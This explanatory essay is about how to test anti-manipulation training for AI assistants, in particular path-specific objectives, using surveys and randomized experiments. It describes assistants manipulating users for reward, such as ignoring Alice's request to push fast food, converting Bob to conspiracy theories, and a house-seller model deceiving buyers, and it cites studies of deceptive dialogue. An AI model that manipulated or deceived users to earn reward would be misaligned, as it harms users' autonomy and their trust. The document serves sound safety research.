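# Measuring whether conversations with an AI assistant change users' beliefs and preferences, as a test of anti-manipulation training

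## What a path-specific objective promises, and what it leaves to be measured

Developers train AI assistants partly on human feedback. People rate an assistant's answers, or pick the better of two, and a learning algorithm adjusts the underlying language model to produce more of what scored well. The score is the assistant's reward. Anti-manipulation training alters this procedure so that an assistant gains no reward by changing what its users believe or want. An assistant trained this way may still change them, and finding out whether it does takes surveys and randomized experiments as well as machine learning. The best developed method of anti-manipulation training is the path-specific objective, and testing it requires knowing exactly what it guarantees.

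An assistant that advises people on food and is rewarded according to their ratings can raise those ratings by giving better advice or by persuading users to want whatever it can most easily supply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health earned more reward than urging her to keep good habits. So the assistant ignores her first request and supports her eating fast food, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. Her high ratings alone can't be used to tell how they came about.

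The same problem had come up earlier with recommender systems, the programs that choose which articles or videos a user sees. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. As Ward, Everitt and colleagues observe in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, a person has to read an answer before rating it, so the answer can influence the rater even in a single exchange. Longer interactions strengthen the incentive. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system loses 100 points the first time it shows conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, because he dislikes them, and gains 100 points each time after that, because he has come to believe them. Over three steps or more, a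 system that maximizes total reward always converts him.

It is less clear how far current language models behave like this than why they might. In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in long conversations, researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritise an outcome, such as steering the user towards one option or making the user more dependent. The model then leaned towards strategies of emotional control. However, a reward in training may work differently from an instruction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, describes a slower danger it calls "preference laundering", in which the system's own objectives become part of what the user wants over long-term use, so the system then appears to be serving the user's wishes.

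### Delicate states and control incentives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) doubt that anyone can write a reward that credits good changes to a user's mind and penalizes bad ones. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A user's political views are the standard example. There may be no defensible ranking of political views for a developer to encode, and even if there is one, people may not trust the developer to describe it. They also note that the law may forbid the reward, as with a trading program that would profit from moving a market price, and that the delicate thing may be the reward mechanism itself, which an agent could alter so that it no longer punishes the alteration.

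Leaving the user's views out of the reward does not help if they affect the ratings, because changing them is still a means to better ratings. This is an instrumental control incentive (hereafter "control incentive"), a concept that Everitt, Carey and colleagues introduced in *Agent Incentives*. A system has a control incentive over a variable if changing that variable is a means to more reward.

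*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both halves of the definition with a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer has no control incentive over it because the decision doesn't affect illness. In a diagram with an arrow for every causal influence, a control incentive over a variable is possible exactly when some chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) pictures the test by splitting the decision into two copies, one that acts on the world only through the variable and one that acts in every other way. If the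 first copy makes a difference to the reward, the incentive exists. The food assistant clearly has this incentive, because its answer affects what the user wants, which affects the rating. The diagram doesn't show how large the incentive is or how many users will end up with different wants.

### Scoring an answer against a default

The path-specific objective cuts the chain. It still rewards an action for its consequences, but only for those that arrive by permitted routes. Write *a* for a candidate answer, *ā* for some default action, *Z*(*a*) for the way the user's mind develops after answer *a*, and *U* for the total reward. Ordinary training looks for the answer with the highest value of

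E[ *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)) ]

and path-specific training looks for the answer with the highest value of

E[ *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) ].

In the second expression, the real candidate answer is received and rated by the mind the user would have had under the default. Farquhar and colleagues derive this from a causal diagram of the whole interaction. They delete the arrows to the user's mind from both the action and the rest of the world, because an answer could otherwise influence the user indirectly, for example by sending them to a one-sided website. This leaves no path from action to mind to reward, so an agent that is optimal for this objective has no control incentive over the user's mind. The calculation takes one decision at a time and assumes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for the later turns.

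Some invented ratings show what difference this makes. Let the default be the plain answer.

| Answer | Effect on the user's view | Rating, mind as changed | Rating, mind as under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 6 | 6 |
| Persuasive | moves towards what the assistant supplies best | 9 | 5 |
| Thorough | moves, because of what the answer contains | 8 | 7 |

Path-specific training selects the thorough answer where ordinary training selects the persuasive one, but the thorough answer still changes the user's view. The path-specific objective would have selected that answer even if a careless slant, rather than its facts, had changed the user's view, as long as a user whose view had not changed would still have rated it 7.

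The objective depends on *Z*(*ā*), which nobody observes because the user did not receive the default. Except for effects over a single step, experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, so the developer has to estimate it in simulation. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set the value. The one they consider most principled is to choose a default policy that people trust and simulate how the user's mind would develop under it. This requires both a good simulator of users and a suitable default. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) would ideally have used the preferences of a user who could take in all existing content and choose freely among it. No data on such a user can exist, so it used a recommender that shows items at random instead. That substitute doesn't carry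 over to a conversational assistant, because a system that produces random text isn't an assistant. An older model or no conversation at all could serve as the default, but the two may produce quite different estimates.

A developer without a simulator can assume a rule for how the user's mind would develop naturally, for instance that people come to favour their favourite topics slightly more over time. This method is only as good as the rule it assumes. The crudest version assumes that the mind stays in its starting state and scores every answer by what the user wanted at the outset. It needs only a record of that state, and it works where the developer expects little natural change.

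Freezing a user's initial preferences has a drawback, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a therapy chatbot for Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot rewarded according to Charlie's initial preferences may be expected to encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a problem for assumed natural development as well. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it, but if his assistant pushes him into the life of a poet, he will come to hate it. His starting preferences favour the push, and so do the preferences he would have had without the assistant, because they are the same. Under both baselines, the assistant's best course is therefore to push, and Derek's mind changes a great deal even though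 none of the assistant's reward comes through that change.

Whichever method the developer picks, the default value must not depend on the action being evaluated or on its effects. Otherwise, the control incentive would return.

### The promise and the assumption behind it

Under a path-specific objective, the assistant is meant to have no incentive to change the user's mind. The user's mind may still change, and the objective does not require the assistant to prevent that. Krueger and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that lacking an incentive to change people's preferences differs from having one to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people should be free to change in response to good arguments and evidence.

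A penalty on changing users' preferences gives a system an incentive to preserve them, whereas a path-specific objective does not create this incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained simulated recommenders with a penalty for departures from users' starting preferences and from how those preferences developed under the random recommender. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the score by starting preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The penalty worked well by those measures, but Ward and colleagues object that such a penalty rewards a system for keeping its user from developing new interests.

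A small grid-world example from Farquhar and colleagues illustrates this indifference. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. The path-specific agent, with the person's position as the delicate state, frozen at "on the path", takes the long path and earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes barged the person into the river by accident. When that happened, it took the short path. Its objective gave it no incentive to push the person in or to put things right afterwards.

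Carroll and colleagues think that looking only at motives defines the problem too narrowly. Under their broader definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how people's preferences develop, by any mechanism, compared with a system that does nothing. An assistant can pass the narrow test and fail the broad one, as Derek's does.

Passing the narrow test makes users safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a property Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling. They suggest political beliefs might be stable in this way, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. This suggestion is weaker for an AI assistant, because influences from many directions partly cancel, while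 a single assistant with a slight slant pushes the millions of people it talks with in the same direction.

The authors are frank about the limits. One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour proves that a system is unstable, but they see no comparable proof of stability, which they describe as empirical and a matter of degree. They also describe how it could fail: the content that interests a user most, given what the user already thinks, might happen to be the content that radicalizes them. A recommender that only wanted to be interesting would then radicalize people with no incentive to do so. An assistant faces a more everyday version of this, since a useful answer often *is* one that changes what somebody believes. (Which of those changes deserve the name of manipulation is a further matter.)

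### The recommender simulation of 2022

Farquhar and colleagues ran into instability in their own experiment. They reused a simulated news service from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation drew a sample of users, and a small neural network chose an article type for each. Users clicked with a probability equal to their interest in that type, and each click earned the network a reward of 1. Users who clicked became more loyal and turned up more often. By assumption, users also grew more interested in whatever the service showed them. Several networks ran in parallel for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best replaced the worst.

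That periodic selection creates the control incentive, because a network that has made its users' tastes more predictable scores better and is copied more. The paper treats users' interests as the delicate state but allows the system to influence their loyalty, on the ground that winning loyalty by good service is acceptable. It then changes the score used for selection in one of three ways. The first computes the score as if users still had their starting interests, the second uses the interests they would have developed under a random recommender, and the third assumes their interests follow a simple rule by which favourites grow slightly stronger.

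Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the random-recommender version marginally ahead. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before. But the drift did not stop, and even a recommender that chose at random, with no learning and so no incentive, caused some. Drift continued because the simulated users' interests changed faster when they saw the same topic more often, and a recommender that predicts well keeps showing people the same topics.

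The experiment included an older remedy from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, which moves each network to a different population of users at every step so that it cannot benefit from changes it has made. If measurement had stopped early in training, this would have looked like the best method, because it slowed learning. Later in training, it improved accuracy but produced more drift than the other methods.

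These older results are little guide to how large any effect on real people would be. The networks had a single layer of 100 units, and the instability came from the borrowed simulation, which Krueger and colleagues had built so that showing users a topic always raises their interest in it. Carroll and colleagues cite the result as a sign that many real domains are unstable, but a simulation with built-in drift can't support that conclusion. The result does show that users can keep changing after an objective has removed the incentive to change them, and that the size of the remaining change has to be measured because it does not follow from the objective. Later work has addressed related problems. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied path-specific objectives to deception in games, and Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty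 Is the Best Policy*, worked on defining and reducing deception, partly with language models. Ward and colleagues leave the question of how much the objective reduces manipulation in practice to further work.

### From simulated interests to real answers

In the simulation, the researchers could read every user's interests directly at every step. With real people, they have to ask questions or observe behaviour, and they first need to decide what to measure. The theoretical papers tend to represent everything in a user's head as one variable, but studies of people need to distinguish beliefs, attitudes and preferences. A *belief* is what a person holds true, for example that a weekly burger harms the heart. An *attitude* is what a person favours or opposes, such as a tax on sugary drinks. A *preference* is what a person would choose when offered both the salad and the burger. A conversation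 can change any one of these without changing the others. Alice might still believe that fast food is bad for her but worry less when she orders it.

A person's *shift* is their answer after the conversation minus their answer before it. If Alice rates the harm of fast food at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 before talking with the assistant and at 64 afterwards, her shift is −6. That number alone does not show that the assistant caused the shift, because Alice may have thought harder the second time or placed the mark a little differently.

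*Random assignment* deals with this. A coin toss or its equivalent decides who talks with the assistant under test and who gets something else, so that before the conversation the groups differ only by chance. The *treatment effect* is the difference in average outcome between the groups:

treatment effect = average outcome with the assistant − average outcome in the comparison group.

Suppose the outcome is the shift, and people who talked with the assistant moved by −6 points on average while the comparison group moved by −4. The treatment effect is −2, and the other four points would have happened anyway. The comparison group defines "no influence" for the experiment, as the default action does for the objective, so the same assistant can have a different treatment effect when the comparison group is different. Because the treatment effect is an average, it is zero for an assistant that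 moves half its users up by ten points and the other half down by ten.

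## Choosing comparisons that test the objective

The measured effect of an assistant depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with a conversation about an unrelated topic shows whether the assistant changes users' beliefs and preferences at all. Comparing it with the same model trained without the anti-manipulation objective shows whether the objective reduced that change. Neither comparison shows whether users' beliefs and preferences still shift in the direction that earns more reward. To test that, the developer has to train the model again with the reward reversed.

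Searching transcripts for manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for recruiting people and measuring changes in their beliefs, though it would be cheaper. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which draws on 1,035 conversations between people and language models, found that the results of methods for detecting such tactics did not track how much people's beliefs changed.

### Comparing with a placebo conversation

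Write *T* for the treatment effect of an assistant measured against a placebo conversation, meaning a conversation on an unrelated topic:

*T* = average outcome with the assistant − average outcome after the placebo conversation

Both groups type to a chatbot and answer the same questions, so *T* excludes the effects of those activities themselves. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how language models influence views on policy, used this kind of comparison. The model in the treatment group had no instruction to persuade anyone, only to withhold its name and maker so that people's opinions of the brand would not affect their reactions. The model in the control group could discuss only travel. Otherwise, people who had just answered questions about a policy might have brought it up and received the treatment by accident.

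Effects measured against other baselines mean something different. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the control group went straight to their final decision without a conversation, so the chatbot's measured effect includes any effect of spending a few minutes talking a problem over. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used static flip cards as its baseline, so it measures what a model adds beyond reading. An assistant could change people's views a lot and still score close to zero if the cards changed them about as much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic, which is closest to the placebo meant here.

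A test of a path-specific objective also benefits from a group of people who talk with the default policy. Their answers show how people's views develop on average under that policy, which the developer otherwise has to simulate. If the simulation predicted no change but people's views moved by four points, the developer trained the assistant on the wrong values for those views.

### Comparing with the same model trained without the objective

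The reduction in influence that the objective brings about is

reduction = |*T*(ordinary training)| − |*T*(path-specific training)|

The absolute value bars mean that only the size of each effect counts. Without them, an assistant that moves people five points one way would seem to differ by ten points of influence from one that moves them five points the other way.

The two assistants should share their starting model, data, learning algorithm and amount of training, and differ only in how the training scores an answer. The choice of comparison changes the apparent effect of training against deception in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to play a house seller, with a penalty for leaving the buyer, another language model, with false beliefs, and report 77.6% less deception.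 That figure compares their best model, which scored 0.11 on their measure of false belief, with a ready-made instruction-tuned model, which scored 0.49, but the two differ in much more than the penalty. The same results include a fairer comparison between two models trained with an algorithm called KTO. The model trained only for success at the task scored 0.44, and the one trained with the penalty added scored 0.29, about a third less. The best model used a different algorithm, PPO, and the results list no PPO model trained for the task alone, so the penalty's share of the larger drop is unknown.

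An assistant can also change users' beliefs and preferences less simply by being less helpful. Sahbane and colleagues built a small game in which one agent sees a number and another has to bet on it, and the first agent can earn points only by influencing the bet. They trained the first agent with a path-specific objective, which excluded any reward gained through the other agent's decision. The first agent then had nothing to gain from any message, and it learned nothing. It deceived no one, so it would do very well in a study that measured only how much agents influence others. A study that compares two trained assistants therefore has to measure how much they help users as well as how much they change users' beliefs and preferences.

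### Reversing the reward

Suppose a food assistant helps people choose between two weekly meal plans, A and B, that are about equally healthy and cost about the same. The developer trains four copies of the model, two with a bonus whenever the user picks A and two with a bonus whenever the user picks B. In each pair, one copy gets ordinary training and the other is trained with the path-specific objective. The developer randomly assigns each participant to one of the four assistants or to a placebo conversation. After the conversation, participants rate their preference from 0 (certainly B) to 100 (certainly A).

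For each kind of training, let *T*(A) be the effect of the assistant whose reward favours A, and *T*(B) the effect of the one whose reward favours B, both in points towards A. Then

shift in the rewarded direction = [*T*(A) − *T*(B)] / 2

common shift = [*T*(A) + *T*(B)] / 2

The shift in the rewarded direction is the part that reverses when the reward does. The common shift stays the same whichever way the reward points. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

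| Training | *T*(A) | *T*(B) | Shift in the rewarded direction | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +7 | −5 | 6 | +1 |
| Path-specific | +3.5 | +2.5 | 0.5 | +3 |

The path-specific objective halved the size of the influence under both rewards, from 7 to 3.5 and from 5 to 2.5. Those sizes hide a change in direction, because even the assistant whose bonus favoured B now moves people towards A. The shift in the rewarded direction fell by more than nine-tenths, from 6 to 0.5, while the common shift tripled to 3. The incentive seems to be gone, but users still move towards A. The model may have learned to favour plan A from its pretraining text, plan A may be easier to describe attractively, or it may suit most people better, in which case good advice would produce the same three-point shift.

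The placebo group cancels out of *T*(A) − *T*(B), so a study without one can still estimate the shift in the rewarded direction. The placebo group is needed only to detect a common shift, in which both assistants push people the same way.

The bonus has to depend on what the user chooses. If it depended on wording, such as how warmly the answer describes plan A, the assistant could earn it without influencing the user. The path-specific objective would not remove that bonus, so both kinds of training would produce an assistant that praises plan A.

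A common shift can also appear when the assistants have no shared leaning. If people are easier to persuade towards A than towards B, two assistants that push equally hard may produce effects such as +7 and −5, which give a common shift of 1. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found such an imbalance in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They instructed a chatbot to argue quietly against each participant's existing view of universal basic income. Compared with people who used an unmodified chatbot, initial opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations towards the policy and initial supporters moved 0.022 away from it. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) By the formulas above, the shift was about 0.04 in the instructed direction and 0.02 in common, in favour of basic income. Part of the imbalance may have arisen because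 the chatbot found more openings to argue for the policy than against it. Participants had on average 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income when the chatbot was instructed to argue for it, and 1.8 when it was instructed to argue against it.

Part of the imbalance may also come from differences between participants. In a single, openly persuasive conversation, the imbalance ran the other way, with supporters moving 0.42 and opponents 0.22. The direction of argument depended on what participants already thought, so the results can't separate the effect of the direction from the effect of who heard it. Only participants with neutral views were assigned a direction at random. A test of a training objective should randomly assign everyone to the A version or the B version, whatever they preferred beforehand.

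Velez and colleagues set the direction with an instruction, which takes minutes to reverse, while reversing a reward takes another training run. But changing the instruction tests how well a model follows instructions and provides little evidence about the objective it learned in training.

Training also involves chance. Two assistants trained on the same reward from different random starting points may talk about the meal plans differently. With only one assistant per reward, researchers could not tell that difference from an effect of the reward, however many people took part. Farquhar and colleagues could run their small simulated recommenders 100 times. Few developers could do that with a language model, but even two or three runs per reward would give some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

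### Why no experiment measures the objective's own quantity

All these comparisons measure changes in people's beliefs and preferences. The path-specific objective concerns the reward an answer would earn if the user had the beliefs and preferences they would have had under the default. Measuring that reward and checking that training increased it would be a more direct test. In a conversation of several turns, this is impossible without further assumptions, even with unlimited participants.

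Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine an effect that runs along some causal paths and not others. In their simplified example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause headaches, for which patients take painkillers, and pneumonia, for which they take antibiotics. Experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it, but cannot show the same for antibiotics. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading patients to take antibiotics, so the calculation needs the pneumonia a patient would get with AZT on the direct path and the pneumonia the same patient would get without AZT on the path through antibiotics. Headaches don't cause this problem because, in the model, they affect survival only through painkillers. Avin and colleagues call a variable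 like pneumonia, which must take different values on different paths, a *recanting witness*. They proved that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness, but can when there is none and no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables.

Any conversation with more than one turn contains a recanting witness. The assistant's first answer changes the situation, for example by leading the user to open an article. The changed situation then affects later ratings both directly, which the objective permits, and through the user's mind, which the objective excludes.

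The proof uses a pair of imaginary worlds that translate easily into a conversation. An assistant can give a plain answer, which is the default, or a candidate answer, and both link to the same article. Users who open the article find it useful, and it also changes their minds. Either is enough for a good rating. Users who do not open it give a good rating half the time. The worlds differ only in who opens the article:

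| Users | World 1: after plain answer | World 1: after candidate | World 2: after plain answer | World 2: after candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | don't open | open | open | open |
| Second third | open | don't open | open | don't open |
| Last third | open | don't open | don't open | don't open |

In both worlds, two-thirds of users open the article after the plain answer and one-third open it after the candidate. Each user receives only one answer, so an experiment can measure these proportions but not the rows of the table. Making everyone open the article, or preventing everyone from opening it, also gives the same results in both worlds.

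The candidate's path-specific score still differs between the two worlds. This score combines the usefulness the user gets after the candidate with the mind the user would have had after the plain answer. In World 1, every user opens the article after exactly one of the two answers, so everyone has a reason to give a good rating and the score is 100%. In World 2, a third of users open it after neither answer, half of that third give a good rating anyway, and the score is about 83%. The plain answer scores 83% in both worlds. Path-specific training should therefore favor the candidate in World 1 and neither answer in World 2, but the developer can't determine by experiment which world the users live in.

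Simulation avoids the problem because a programmer can run the same simulated user twice. Models in which every influence is linear also avoid it, as Avin and colleagues note, but people's reactions to a conversation are unlikely to be linear. Experimenters can instead test a consequence of the objective. If the assistant gains nothing by changing users' preferences, there should be little reason for the shift in those preferences to reverse when the reward is reversed.

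### When the shift follows the reward without an incentive

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. A new player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive weapon tends to conclude that the weapon won the fight, and buys it. To stop the game from exploiting this, the designer has the algorithm predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

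The correction succeeds if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that works the same way. The player learns from either opponent that swords are useful, and a player with the original ranking would buy the cheaper one. The correction can fail if the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. These two changes always occur together in the algorithm's data, so it could fit the data equally well by predicting purchases from the ranking or from the knowledge. If it uses the knowledge, restoring the original ranking changes nothing, and the algorithm keeps choosing opponents with maces.

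The meal-plan assistant could do the same. Suppose the developer treats preferences as delicate but lets the assistant teach people to cook. Each version of the assistant then teaches the recipes in the plan it is rewarded for, A or B. People tend to prefer food they know how to cook, so their preferences shift toward the rewarded plan, even though the assistant was trying to change their knowledge. The teaching may be good, in which case the shift is a side effect of legitimate work. But if training used knowledge of recipes as a proxy for preference, the assistant is in effect still rewarded for changing preferences. Either case could produce the same shift of, say, two points toward the rewarded plan.

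*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses the term *impact incentive* for both cases. A system has an impact incentive over a variable if it influences that variable as a means to reward or as a predictable side effect of behaving optimally. Reversing the reward therefore tests for an impact incentive, which is broader than the control incentive that the path-specific objective removes. In the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Armstrong argued that calling such influence a side effect understates the danger, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

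The objective still removes some steering. A reader's comment in the same discussion imagines a website that suggests five posts in a row. Users click on a cat post half the time and leave otherwise. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but those who do come to like pandas and click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 1, so a system that maximizes clicks shows pandas. If the posts are instead scored as if users' opinions had not changed, the panda posts earn only about 0.7 clicks, and the system shows cats. In this example, the extra clicks come entirely from the changed opinion, and that change comes with no other effect the system is allowed to pursue.

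If a shift in the rewarded direction remains, the developer can train another pair of assistants that treat knowledge of the recipes as delicate too. If the shift then disappears, it probably depended on that knowledge. The drawback is that this training gives an assistant less reason to teach anyone anything, as happened with the agent in the betting game.

The main patterns of results, and what they support, are these:

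| Ordinary training: rewarded direction | Path-specific: rewarded direction | Path-specific: common shift | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Near zero | Near zero | The reward no longer steers people, and the assistant moves them little on average |
| Clear | Near zero | Clear | The reward no longer steers people, but something both versions share does, as with the meal plans |
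| Clear | Smaller, but not zero | Any | The objective removed part of the incentive, or all of it while a side effect remains |
| Clear | About the same | Any | The objective failed, or the reward acts mostly through a permitted route |
| Near zero | Near zero | Any | Nothing about the objective, because ordinary training produced no steering to remove |
| Near zero | Clear | Any | The path-specific training introduced steering, or the training runs differ by chance |

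An effect counts as "near zero" only if it is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and showing that takes many more participants than detecting a large effect. A result near zero can also occur because the conversation was too short for the assistant to use what it learned in training. A clear effect from the ordinary assistants would show that the conversation was long enough for a trained assistant to steer people.

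### What researchers have tested so far

Searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found no study that trains a conversational assistant on a path-specific objective and then measures the beliefs of people who talk with it. One may exist on a laboratory's website or in a forum. The published tests of path-specific objectives closest to conversation are the two games by Sahbane and colleagues, which each last a single step and involve no people. In the game without the bet, a player who may be weak or strong chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees that choice decides whether to attack. Ordinary training taught the player to bluff when weak, while training on the path-specific objective taught it to behave honestly.

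Studies with people have tested remedies other than training or measured outcomes other than belief change. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested warnings that point out manipulative tactics during a conversation. Participants moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. This is a large effect, but the warnings did not change the chatbot's training. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared differently trained models. Its participants preferred a model fine-tuned on people's preferences to the base model, and the fine-tuning also made the model more sycophantic. But the comparison measured which model people liked, not whether it changed their beliefs.

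Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a full test in *RLHS*. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using a language model in place of human raters. The model rated one version's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's only after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out. The second method resembles a path-specific objective in that the assistant no longer gets a better rating by giving the customer false hopes.

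Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to one version or the other, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants picked from a short list of questions and received answers prepared in advance, so these were not free conversations. Right after deciding, both groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 out of 5 with the ordinary version and 3.69 with the other. After they learned whether the product met their requirements, satisfaction with the ordinary version fell to 2.65, while satisfaction with the other was still about the same, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the ordinary version and 23% for the other.

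This comparison between two kinds of training is strong evidence that the change in feedback helped people. It had no placebo group and no reversed reward, so it cannot separate the rewarded part of the remaining influence from the common part. The fall in satisfaction suggests that many customers of the ordinary version had believed something false about what they were buying, but nobody asked them what they believed. A question before the reveal would have measured this belief directly, for example by asking how likely they thought it was that the television had the resolution they needed.

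## Asking people what they believe before and after a conversation

It is easy to ask people about a television's resolution, because the question is clear and has a right answer. Most beliefs that an assistant might shift are vaguer, so the shift researchers measure depends partly on how they word the question, what scale they offer and when they ask.

### One statement for everyone, or each person's own

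*The Hidden Puppet Master* used fixed statements, each written to match an incentive hidden in the chatbot's instructions. For example, participants who asked whether to start investing rated how strongly they believed that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Everyone who brings the same question rates the same statement, so their answers are easy to average. But a fixed statement may not capture what someone thinks, since a person who trusts index funds and regards all other investments as gambling has no obvious way to rate this one.

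Researchers can instead ask participants to rate a statement of their own view. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and why they believed it. A language model summarized each description in a single statement, which the participant rated before and after talking with an AI that argued against it. Participants also said whether the statement summarized their view accurately, and the researchers excluded 88 people from the second experiment who said it did not.

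A restated belief is one the participant actually holds, but the restatement can also include their evidence for it. If it reads "The moon landing was faked, as the waving flag proves", someone who learns why the flag moved may lower their rating and still think the landing was faked. Costello and colleagues therefore gave one group statements that left out the participants' own evidence, and talking to the AI still reduced belief.

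Restated beliefs are poorly suited to a test that reverses the reward, because the test must score everybody in the same direction, such as "towards plan A", and beliefs in people's own words point in many directions. A developer who knows what the reward favours can instead write the fixed statement before recruiting anyone.

Clear wording helps people understand a question, but it does much less to make them give the same answer twice. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Improving the wording of four questions from a national election survey made no clear difference to how often answers changed.

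People can be this inconsistent without being confused. Someone who picks the option they favour 87% of the time will give different answers to the same two-option question, asked twice, with probability 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23%. In most of Jenke and King's questions, people chose between invented candidates described by lists of attributes, so the rate for a plain statement about burgers could be lower. Some of the noise would remain however well the researchers wrote the statement.

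### Sliders, seven-point scales and averages

*The Hidden Puppet Master* used a slider from 0 to 100 to reduce bunching at the ends of the scale and pick up smaller shifts. Research on measurement only weakly supports this choice. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), which used personality questionnaires, found that two to five options gave less precise measurements, but that going beyond six didn't improve precision, even with a slider. Lewis and Erdinc (2017) found no difference in reliability between seven-point, eleven-point and slider questions about how people experience a product. Average scores did differ, so a study shouldn't switch scales halfway through. According to *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (2025), researchers still don't agree on how to determine the best number of options.

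A rough calculation suggests that the choice of scale also matters only modestly for detecting a three-point shift, though this is not quite the same as reliability in a personality questionnaire. Seven marks spread over 100 points are 16.7 points apart, and rounding each answer to the nearest mark adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4.8. If shifts on a slider have a standard deviation of 16, rounding both answers raises it to about 17.4, so the study needs about 18% more participants for the same precision. The slider's advantage is smaller if people can't place it accurately to within a few points.

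Averaging a person's answers to several statements reduces noise. If the noise in each answer is independent and has a standard deviation of 12 points, the noise in the average of four answers has a standard deviation of 6. However, the average is more sensitive than a single answer only if the conversation shifts the answers to most of the statements. If the assistant shifts one of the four answers by 8 points, the average moves by only 2, so the effect falls to a quarter while the noise only halves. Several statements therefore work well for measuring a broad attitude, such as how worried people are about their diet, but a single well-chosen statement is better for a narrow claim that the reward favours.

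### Confidence, and paying for accuracy

Alice might rate the harm of fast food at 70 both before and after talking with her assistant, but feel unsure the first time and certain the second. Her ratings alone would show no change. The slider that Costello and colleagues used runs from "definitely false" through "uncertain" to "definitely true", so it captures some of a person's confidence. But it can't distinguish a person at 50 who has weighed strong evidence on both sides from one who has never thought about the matter. *The Hidden Puppet Master* asked for a separate confidence rating before and after the conversation, which can show when an assistant has made people more certain of an opinion they already held.

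Researchers can also pay people for accurate answers. A *quadratic scoring rule* sets the payment so that people expect to earn most by reporting exactly what they believe. Let *r* be the probability a participant gives that a statement is true. One version, in dollars, pays

1 − (1 − *r*)² if the statement is true, and 1 − *r*² if it is false.

Take a customer who thinks there is a 70% chance that a television has the resolution they need:

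| Reported chance | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment, for someone who believes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

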